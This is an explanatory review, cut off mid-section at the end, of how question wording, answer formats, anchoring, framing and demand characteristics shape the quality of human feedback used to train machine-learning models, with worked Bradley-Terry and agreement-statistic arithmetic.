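# How interface design and question wording affect the quality of human feedback for machine learning

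## What do people do when they give feedback to a model, and what makes it good?

In machine learning, human feedback is any judgement, label, correction or answer from a person that developers use to train or adjust a model. Someone who marks an email as spam gives feedback, as does a worker who picks the better of two chatbot replies. Researchers call anyone who gives feedback for a dataset, paid or not, an annotator. Annotators' answers depend on what they think, but also on the wording of the question, the answers on offer, the instructions, and whatever else the screen shows.

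The best-known use of such feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. It became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Other models now write much of the training data that people once supplied. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that machine-made preference data performs about as well as human data in academic studies, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

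### The forms feedback takes

Suppose a developer wants to improve a model that summarises news articles. An annotator could help in any of these ways.

| Form | What the annotator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Puts an output in a category | "Contains a factual error" |
| Rating | Gives one output a score | 4 out of 5 |
| Pairwise comparison | Sees two outputs and picks the better one | Summary B |
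| Correction | Changes the output | Replaces a wrong date |
| Free text | Comments in their own words | "Too long, and the verdict comes last" |
| Answer to a question | Supplies information that the system or its developer lacks | "Yes, mention the price" |

Surveys classify feedback in slightly different ways. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 141 papers, also includes demonstrations, in which a person performs the task for the model to copy. Demonstrations are common in robotics.

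Each of these forms of feedback can be treated as a choice from a set of options. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six forms this way, using a formalism from Jeon and colleagues (2020). In a comparison, the options are the two items shown, and in a rating, they are the values on the scale. A person who corrects a robot's path chooses among all possible changes to that path, and a person who demonstrates a path chooses among all possible paths. The learning algorithm then infers what the person values from which option they chose and which they didn't. Whoever designs the screen therefore also decides what a click means. If there is no "tie" button, for example, a click on A may indicate a strong preference or indifference.

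Feedback chosen from a small set of options is quick to give but loses detail. *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2021) observed that binary feedback is easy to collect but can oversimplify what people intend, while free text conveys intentions better but is vaguer and harder for a machine to interpret. Demonstrations and descriptions also take more effort from the annotator. For language models, developers have mostly settled on pairwise comparison. One reason, according to Lambert, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

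### From a click to a trained model

RLHF has three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs annotators prefer. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

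The human part is the middle step, in which an annotator reads a request and two replies, forms an impression, and translates it into one of the available answers. The developer's software usually simplifies that answer further. For its early Claude models, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but trained the reward model only on which reply the annotator preferred. Other answers are discarded entirely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Commercial buyers discard data too. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, small by industry standards, in which the early batches are used largely for calibration and lose the most data to quality problems.

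Metz and colleagues describe feedback as a measurement that depends on the state of the annotator (what they know, how tired they are), the interface (what it displays and which responses it allows) and the model. A standard reward model is trained only on the request, the two replies and the annotator's choice, so training treats any effect the interface had on that choice as if the replies had caused it.

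How much that matters depends on the preference model, the formula by which a learning algorithm assumes that people turn what they value into choices. Nearly all reward models for language use one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score r and assumes

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between scores counts; adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. With equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the quantity −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. If a share s of annotators chooses A over B, that average is lowest when logistic(r(A) − r(B)) equals s, which means

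r(A) − r(B) = ln(s / (1 − s)).

If one wording of the question leads 60% of annotators to choose A and another leads 70% to choose it, the learned reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, under the first wording and ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, under the second. The gap roughly doubles when ten annotators in a hundred change their answer. It changes even faster towards the ends of the range, where a move from 90% to 95% adds about 0.75.

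Careless clicking weakens a measured preference but doesn't reverse it. If a fifth of annotators answer at random, a true 70% preference for output A becomes 66%, and the log-odds gap between the outputs shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. A still wins, and more data makes the estimate more precise. Question wording that pushes all annotators the same way can make the wrong output win, and more data collected with that wording only makes the error look more certain.

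These figures assume many answers to a single pair. When a dataset has only one answer per pair, the reward model combines information from thousands of different pairs, so biases that vary randomly between pairs largely cancel out. A bias that always favours the same kind of reply, such as the longer one, remains, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce more replies of that kind.

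The arithmetic rests on the assumption that each output has one fixed strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works well. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert also lists where it fails: preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that the reward model reduces to a single number.

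### Four measures of quality

Accuracy is how often feedback matches an answer known or taken to be right. Agreement is how often different annotators give the same answer to the same item. Consistency is how often the same annotator gives the same answer when asked again, or when asked in an equivalent way. Helpfulness is how much a piece of feedback improves the model or completes the information it needs. Metz and colleagues condensed the terms used in the literature into a longer list of seven criteria. Two of these concern the annotator's experience, namely how fully a form of feedback lets people express what they mean and how much effort it takes.

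Researchers report agreement far more often than consistency, and they usually correct it for luck. Imagine two annotators who mark summaries as acceptable or not and give the same verdict on 80% of them. If each says "acceptable" half the time, two coins would match on 50% of items. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

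kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each say "acceptable" 90% of the time, chance alone yields 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 80% raw agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people graded how relevant engineering documents were to a search. Two pairs of them had almost identical raw agreement, 76.7% and 77.2%, but kappas of 0.51 and 0.36. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 52% agreement in the first pair and 64% in the second. Raw agreement is therefore a poor way to compare interfaces, since a new answer format can change how often people use each option.

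High agreement between annotators does not guarantee that each one scores consistently over time, or the reverse. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses from 1 to 5. Their agreement was low, at 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles ordered scales and annotators who each see only some of the items. Yet when the same people saw a pair again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. That standard is lenient, since random scores would meet it about half the time, but a perfect record still suggests that the annotators had stable views and read the scale differently from each other. Averaging their scores would hide this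 real difference.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Annotators scored texts for how subjective they were, and their first scores barely correlated. When two of them scored 250 of the texts again, their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). Measuring only the final agreement would have missed how much both annotators' scores had changed.

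People can be inconsistent when they compare pairs of chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. When they had originally called one answer only slightly better, they preferred the same answer in 17 of 29 comparisons, or 58.6%. If people choose the answer they really lean towards with probability p on each day, independently and with no ties, their two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% then implies a p of about 80%, and 58.6% implies about 71%. The sample is small, but because of this result the researchers tested their models only on the clear preferences.

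Researchers rarely check whether annotators give the same answer when asked the same question again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, of which 56 reported how consistent annotators were with themselves. This check matters most for subjective tasks, where annotators may disagree because they hold different opinions or because each of them is answering half at random. Researchers can distinguish these causes only by repeating questions to the same annotators.

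High agreement and consistency don't guarantee accuracy. If a screen shows a wrong prediction and every annotator accepts it, both today and next week, agreement and consistency are perfect even though every answer is wrong.

Unlike the other qualities, helpfulness depends on the learner as well as on the person. A thousand correct labels for spam that a filter already catches will hardly improve the filter. Sincere feedback can even do harm. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments by Knox and Stone in which people trained simulated agents by giving rewards, for example to lead a robot frog to water. People gave more positive than negative rewards, so many agents that valued long-term reward avoided the water, because reaching it ended the episode and the rewards. The trainers had done nothing wrong by ordinary standards of teaching. Knox and Stone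 eventually fixed the problem by designing a different algorithm, without asking the trainers to do anything differently.

### Framing and anchoring

Two findings from psychology explain why how people are asked can affect all four measures. One is the framing effect, a change in people's answers when a question is put differently but its content stays the same. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people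 would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group's answers place the sure programme 0.94 above the gamble, and the second group's answers place it 1.27 below. A reward model would learn opposite preferences from two descriptions of the same choice. The usual quality checks would miss this, because each group shows a clear majority, the question has no official right answer, and people asked the same version twice could give the same answer both times. Detecting the effect requires varying the wording and comparing the answers.

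Anchoring happens when a value or answer that people see first pulls their later judgements towards it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not weaken the effect, which suggests that bonuses for annotators may not solve the problem.

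The same article describes another experiment that is closer to interface design. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named a value so that the odds were 9 to 1 that the truth lay on a given side of it. A second group received the first group's median values and had to state the odds. The two tasks are formally equivalent, so the second group should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. The second group was also more accurate. Events they gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, whereas events the first group put at 10% happened 24% of the time. The answer format affected accuracy here, and it was not obvious beforehand which format would be better.

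### How the subject formed

Machine learning researchers took up these questions by building systems that ordinary people could train. In 2003, Fails and Olsen brought the term "interactive machine learning" into human-computer interaction with Crayons, a program that learned to separate foreground from background in a picture. Users painted a few strokes, immediately saw the program's attempt, and painted again where it had failed, so what they chose to teach depended on what the screen showed them.

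In 2014, Amershi and colleagues drew on a decade of such studies and titled one section "Users Are People, Not Oracles". In machine learning, an oracle is a source that answers any query from a learning algorithm. Cakmak and colleagues had found that people teaching a robot grew annoyed at its constant questions, and some admitted that they had stopped paying attention. Thomaz and Breazeal had asked people to train a simulated agent to bake a cake by rewarding what it had just done. Participants also rewarded objects they wanted the agent to use next, such as an empty bowl, although the instructions said they could not tell it what to do. The algorithm treated these rewards as feedback on past actions. When the researchers added a way to give guidance, the agent learned significantly better.

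Other studies in the review changed only what people saw. Users of Fogarty and colleagues' image classifier trained significantly better models when the screen showed only the best and worst matches instead of the whole ranked list. Rosenthal and Dey varied the information shown with requests for labels. People labelled most accurately when they saw enough context and the system's prediction, but not how uncertain the system was. More information did not always help, and the designers needed experiments to find out which kind did.

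Language researchers took up the question somewhat later. Wang and colleagues surveyed systems that improve language models with human feedback and found that language-processing specialists had designed most of them. They warned that a poor interface makes feedback more likely to be "inconsistent, incorrect, or even misleading". Their warning was more a call for research than a summary of it, though they pointed to three lines of work: Wallace and colleagues on interpretation cues, which show annotators what a model predicts or why; Schoch and colleagues on how questions are framed; and Rao and Daumé on asking questions that bring useful answers.

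RLHF has since made such feedback a large business, but Lambert, writing in November 2026, still calls the design of these interfaces "more of an art than a science". Lambert also lists how to measure an interface's influence on the data it produces as one of the field's open questions.

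## Does the wording of a question change the answer?

Survey researchers have known for decades that it can. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites a well-known example in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them, even though the two questions are logically equivalent. Answers about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than answers about facts. This is a problem for machine learning because a chatbot's training depends heavily on people's opinions about which reply is better.

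### How a question can favour one model

Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020) applied this worry to the evaluation of machine-generated text in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* Researchers in that field often ask people to compare a new model's output with an older one's. These judgements closely resemble the ones used to train reward models, so a question that biases one kind would presumably bias the other.

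Schoch and colleagues describe positive or negative framing as one risk. Suppose a researcher's own model wrote sentence A and an older model wrote sentence B. They warn that asking "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" could lead people to see more fluency in A. Their neutral version is "How do sentence A and sentence B compare in terms of fluency?" The biased question presupposes that A is more fluent, so anyone who prefers B has no natural answer. It therefore goes further than Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where both versions had the same content.

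A leading question does most harm when the researcher's model always supplies sentence A. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the new model's sentence and the wording adds ten percentage points to whatever appears as A. If the new model is always A, it wins 80% of comparisons. If the software assigns the letters at random, it wins 80% of the time as A and 60% as B, which averages out at the true 70%. Random assignment cancels this bias only because the wording favours a letter, so it would not correct for a question that favours one model's style.

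A task description can favour one model's style by creating demand characteristics, which the psychologist Martin Orne defined in 1959 as cues that reveal what the researcher expects, so that participants adjust their answers to fit. Schoch and colleagues imagine a researcher whose model writes formal sentences and always ends them with a full stop. Without noticing the connection, the researcher writes in the task description that sentences ending in a full stop are more formal than those ending in an exclamation mark. Annotators now know which answer the researcher expects, and paid annotators have an extra reason to give it. This bias is hard to separate from ordinary guidance, because every description of the task has to explain what counts as formal, but the explanation becomes a problem when it describes one model's habits.

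Examples in the instructions can also act as anchors. A researcher who has read a model's outputs throughout its development may choose examples of "formal" sentences that happen to resemble those outputs. Annotators then compare every output with the examples, which gives the model an unintended advantage.

None of this is experimental evidence. *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* is an opinion paper, and Schoch and colleagues say they used hypothetical examples because researchers so rarely publish their questions. They sampled 81 papers with "generation" in the title from four language-processing conferences in 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that included a human evaluation, only 8 (16%) reported the wording of their questions. Readers of the other 43 cannot check whether the wording favoured one model, so a bias could easily go unnoticed. The survey did not measure how often such bias occurs.

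### Favouring the interviewer's product

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) found experimental evidence for demand characteristics in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, including 250 auto rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute. Each man watched a 21-second music video on two phones, one after the other, and said which looked better or whether they looked the same. The interviewer, reading from a script, mentioned that one phone "uses my new player".

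In the first experiment, participants compared the same video in the same player on two identical phones. Of the 200 participants, 103 preferred the video on the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other, and 56 correctly said the two looked the same. The bias was largest when a foreign researcher interviewed drivers through a translator, with 35 choosing the video on her phone and 7 choosing the other. When a local researcher interviewed drivers alone, 19 chose the video on the interviewer's phone and 9 chose the other.

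These counts also show how a bias can raise agreement. With the local interviewer, two drivers picked at random would give the same answer 36% of the time, and 22 of the 50 drivers (44%) gave the right answer. With the foreign interviewer, agreement rises to 53%, but only 8 of 50 (16%) gave the right answer. A developer who chose between the two set-ups by agreement alone would pick the one with less accurate answers.

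Dell and colleagues then made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 to 120 × 90 pixels and halving its frame rate. For a baseline, they removed only the phrases about "my new player" from the script. In the other conditions, the interviewer claimed the worse video as her own.

| Participants and script | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
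| Drivers, no claim | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer's claim | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer's claim | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, no claim | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer's claim | 10 | 38 | 2 |

A few words in the script shifted the drivers from clearly preferring the better video to slightly preferring the worse one. The 27 to 19 majority for the worse video could easily be chance (p = 0.24), but the shift from the baseline is very unlikely to be (p < 0.001). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, ignoring "same" answers, the better video scored 2.25 higher than the worse one in the baseline and 0.35 lower with the foreign interviewer. The students still preferred the better video, but less strongly.

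Asking people to explain their choices may not expose this bias, because a convincing explanation is weak evidence that feedback is sound. Many of Dell and colleagues' participants gave detailed reasons, including a student who praised the "better frame rate" of one of two identical videos. The researchers concluded that participants weren't just being polite and seemed to believe what they said.

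The size of the effect may not carry over to annotation. The study involved only men in one city, and its design does not separate the effect of the foreign interviewer's status from that of the translator. Online annotators also have no interviewer to please. Still, *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) concludes that the problem persists in fully automated experiments. One of its tests used a virtual reality illusion that makes people feel another body is their own. The design gave away the hypothesis, and participants' responses fitted it even when they had not experienced the illusion. A screen that labels one reply "our new model" gives annotators a similar hint.

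### When a reference answer raises agreement

Annotators who score chatbot replies sometimes see a reference reply for comparison. Novikova and colleagues found that this makes different people's scores more alike. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh later suspected that anchoring was part of the reason, in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020).

One study recruited 77 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The annotators judged 50 sets of replies from three chatbots for readability (roughly, whether a reply was fluent and grammatical) and coherence (whether it fitted the conversation). They could use any number as a score. In two of the four conditions, the screen showed a reference reply with a score of 100. The conditions also differed in whether annotators rated readability and coherence on the same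 screen.

Santhanam and colleagues describe their results as consistency, but they measured agreement between annotators. Their statistic, the intraclass correlation, approaches 1 when annotators agree on which replies to score high and which to score low.

| Condition | Mean score | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions, no reference | 58.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
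| Both questions, reference | 72.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One question at a time, no reference | 61.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One question at a time, reference | 69.0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference raised the mean score by 14 points in one layout and 8 in the other, which is consistent with anchoring on 100. Agreement increased in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the fourth.

The extra agreement could be good or bad, depending on its cause. A uniform pull towards 100 isn't enough to explain it, because that would shrink the differences between replies about as much as the differences between annotators, and the statistic compares the two. The reference may have given everyone the same unit, which would be harmless. Without a shared unit, one annotator may score a reply 50 and another may score it 500, even if they think equally well of it. But annotators may also have begun to score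 each reply by its resemblance to the reference, in which case they would agree more because they were all wrongly giving low scores to sensible but unusual replies.

The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the reference text and the number 100 always appeared together and there were no correct scores to compare the ratings with. Santhanam and colleagues say only that anchoring may explain the increase. Two other patterns in their data give reason to be cautious about treating agreement as a sign of quality. Annotators who finished faster than average agreed more with each other than slower ones did, and people with no experience of similar evaluations tended to agree more than those who had some. The groups are small, but neither pattern is what one would expect if agreement reflected care or skill.

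### What people do when they know they are training an AI

Annotators usually know that their answers will train a model, and knowing this can change what they answer. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

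In the first experiment, 213 participants each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half of them from an AI and half from other people. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. They did not mention training to the other 103.

The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers (p = 0.01), but the two groups responded similarly to fair offers. The reported t statistic of 2.62 implies a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations between the groups' acceptance rates for unfair offers, a small to moderate effect. Whether the offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

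Participants may have rejected unfair offers to get better offers for themselves in the later session. To test this, a second experiment added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group also rejected unfair offers more often.

The reward that the title says people forgo was small. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents, or less than a cent on average. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that an AI was learning from them, while the control group did not. Some of the difference may therefore come from feeling watched, which could make people behave more fairly whether or not they want to teach an AI.

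Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended the work to five experiments with the same broad result. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's report on the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Kool told the trade publication Government Technology that participants who returned two or three days later still played as they had before, even after the researchers explained that they were no longer training an AI. If a remark about training can affect later sessions, an annotator who has seen one wording of a question may carry its influence into the next, so researchers who want to compare two wordings should give them to separate groups of people.

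*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments in which self-interest conflicted with fairness. Some participants learned that they would train an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. The profitable strategy was to accept unfair offers, which would earn them money immediately and teach the AI to accept unfair proposals later. Participants rejected the unfair offers anyway. The researchers interpret this as intuition overriding deliberation, but someone who valued fairness and had thought carefully would make the same choices.

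Whether the changed answers are worse depends on what the developer wants them for. A developer who wants to predict how people will behave in a negotiation needs the choices people make when nobody mentions training, while one who wants an AI to treat people fairly may prefer the choices they make with the AI in mind. A question such as "Which reply do you prefer?" leaves the annotator to guess which kind of choice the developer wants.

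### Asking about facts or about rules

The gap between what a developer asks and what the developer wants to know can also affect content moderation. A company that wants to detect posts that break its rules might ask annotators whether a post contains insulting language, and then let software apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that this is not equivalent to asking annotators whether the post breaks the rule.

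The researchers wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of the three features. Another twenty people saw the code, said whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their verdict.

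The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the two conditions by about 10 percentage points per item for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. On average, answers to the factual questions implied more violations. If 60% of annotators see a forbidden feature in a photo of a meal but only 40% think the meal breaks the policy, majority votes on the two questions give opposite labels. Models trained on the factual labels also found more violations than human judges did in all four settings.

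Missing context does not explain the difference. In an added condition, the researchers stated the purpose of the factual questions, for example to find out whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", but the answers still differed from direct judgements of the rule.

Arithmetic may explain part of it. If annotators wrongly tick each absent feature 5% of the time, an item with none of the three features will count as a violation 14% of the time, because one mistake is enough (1 − 0.95³). This wouldn't explain why people ticked 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they did not know the rule. But that comparison isn't entirely fair either, because someone who has just said that a meal is allowed has little reason to tick a forbidden feature.

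The two questions ask for different things, so this is not strictly a framing effect. If a model will judge whether something breaks a rule, annotators should answer that same question.

### Evidence from language model feedback

Experiments that change only the question put to annotators of chatbot replies are hard to find. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context, and that they interpret identical questions differently. However, their main figures measure the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, not of changing the question. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing these annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

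Two experiments come closer to testing how question wording affects feedback on text. Kern and colleagues trained language models on labels from five versions of a hate speech task, but the versions differed in their screens and the order of the questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question, but its participants compared paths rather than texts.

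Cost may be one reason for the gap. If one wording leads 60% of annotators to choose reply A and another leads 70%, a researcher testing a single pair of replies needs about 350 annotators per wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With many pairs, the researcher needs fewer annotators but more replies and a more careful analysis. A developer who wants to know whether the wording also changes the trained chatbot has to pay for a second training run.

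### Reporting the question

Readers could at least judge the wording for themselves if researchers published it, but two reviews found that most papers left the question out. Schoch and colleagues found that 16% of papers (8 of 51) shared their questions. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a separate review by Howcroft and colleagues (2020) that put the share at 35%. Sampling error alone probably doesn't account for the difference, since the 95% confidence interval around the 16% figure runs from about 8% to 28%. The two reviews covered different sets of papers.

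The name of a quality doesn't tell readers exactly what raters were asked to judge. Schoch and colleagues point out that researchers use "naturalness", "grammaticality" and "fluency" with overlapping definitions, so whether two studies use the same term may not show whether they measured the same thing. Santhanam and colleagues published their definitions, and described a readable reply as one that is easy to understand, fluent, grammatical and free of consecutive repeated words. Another researcher might have called the same combination "fluency", and a reader who saw only that label would not know that repetition counted.

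As a remedy, Schoch and colleagues proposed that published results include a standard description called a human evaluation statement. It would give each question's type, scale and exact wording, the order of questions, the number per annotator, and the definition of each quality being judged. It would also say who the annotators were, how they were recruited and what they were paid. Schoch and colleagues suggest that readers treat a study's results with scepticism until its wording is reported. They compare choices about question design to a model's hyperparameters, the settings developers adjust before training, which can change which model performs best.

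*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a broader checklist for evaluating large language models. Its six headings are consistency, scoring criteria, how well the test set distinguishes between models, user experience, responsibility (including bias and privacy) and scalability. This too is a position paper, and its recommendations rest largely on psychology and earlier studies of interfaces. It cites a finding by Belz and colleagues that fewer than 5% of human evaluations are repeatable, which suggests that missing details are a problem in practice as well as in principle.

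People tend to believe text that is easy to read, so a question such as "How accurate is this answer, from 1 to 5?" may partly measure the answer's style. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting the answer into single factual claims and having annotators check each one. They found that 9 of 19 papers sampled from leading medical journals had used rating scales to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete. Such ratings could make a fluent model look closer to a doctor's standard than it is.

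Publishing the wording also helps when nobody has made a mistake. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset from 3,603 annotators in five countries and prints the instruction they received, which was to rank replies by their "personal preferences, values, and interests". The researchers wanted individual opinions and told annotators not to apply an external standard. Anyone who reuses the data can see this and avoid treating the top-ranked reply as the most accurate.

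## Does it matter whether people rate, rank or press a button?

Annotators who score replies with a number can give a developer different information from annotators who choose the best reply, even when they all see the same question and replies. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, calls the choice between ratings and rankings the largest decision in collecting preferences. Developers who train on comparisons often keep ratings as extra information.

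### What each format records

A chatbot might give a traveller two replies that both have the wrong departure time, one much politer than the other. An annotator who rates the replies can give both 1 out of 5, but one who has to pick the better reply will probably choose the polite one. The reward model then learns that the polite reply is better, but not that both are useless.

| Format | What it records | What it hides |
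|---|---|---|
| Single rating | How good one reply seems | Differences smaller than one step, and how each person uses the scale |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two replies is better | Whether either is any good |
| Full ranking | The order of several replies | The size of the gaps between them |
| "Tie" or "can't tell" | That the annotator sees no winner | Whether both are good, both are bad or the item is too hard |
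| Thumbs up or down | That a user reacted to one reply | The reason, and the views of everyone who pressed nothing |
| Comment | A reason, and often a remedy | How much the problem matters |
| Direct edit | An example of something better | Whether the person approved of what they left alone |

A full ranking gets more comparisons out of each reading. Ordering five replies implies a winner for all ten possible pairs. But the ten comparisons aren't independent, because misreading one reply can spoil the four pairs that include it.

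### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Developers can turn ratings into preferences by assuming that people prefer whichever reply they scored higher. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this assumption on replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Human annotators scored single replies from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared the same replies in pairs and could answer "equal".

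Ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs. Most of these conflicts involved a tie in one format. Only the ratings were tied in 27.5% of all pairs, and only the comparison was tied in 17.5%. The two formats produced opposite winners in another 14.2%, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

It is hard to tell how much of the conflict between ratings and comparisons is due to the format, because people also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in their main experiment agree 63.1% of the time. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore account for most of the conflict.

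The format may still change what people pay attention to. In one example, annotators who compared two replies liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the replies marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. The two formats also tended to give conflicting results when the replies were close in quality, which is when a small shift in attention is most likely to change the winner.

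*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found a much closer match between ratings and preferences when the same people gave both. Annotators scored two replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then said which they preferred and by how much. After the researchers combined several people's answers and removed outliers, preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. This design favours consistency, because annotators who have just given one reply a 4 and the other a 2 are unlikely to prefer the second. Yet when two replies had equal helpfulness scores, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, because the five-point scale was too coarse to record the difference.

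In the cleanest comparison of the two formats, experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert both rated and compared the paintings in one category. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts put the paintings in the same order and 0 when there is no overall agreement. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

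The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 scores. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they used equal numbers of each. However, comparisons within a category cannot show whether the best landscape is better than the best figure painting. The researchers therefore set a common scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, and used the comparisons to order the paintings.

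### Which format trains the better model

When training reward models, the choice between ratings and comparisons seems to matter less than whether the developer uses the strength of the preference, though the measured differences are all small. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same replies, then tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two replies. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. The model trained only on which reply won each comparison scored 91.5%, which rose to 92.7% when training gave more weight to strong preferences. Training on ratings first and then on weighted comparisons gave 93.7%.

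Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on each format, but with feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo, because they had too little human data. Each reward model picked the best of 64 replies from Alpaca-7B. Human annotators then compared these picks with replies from DaVinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model.

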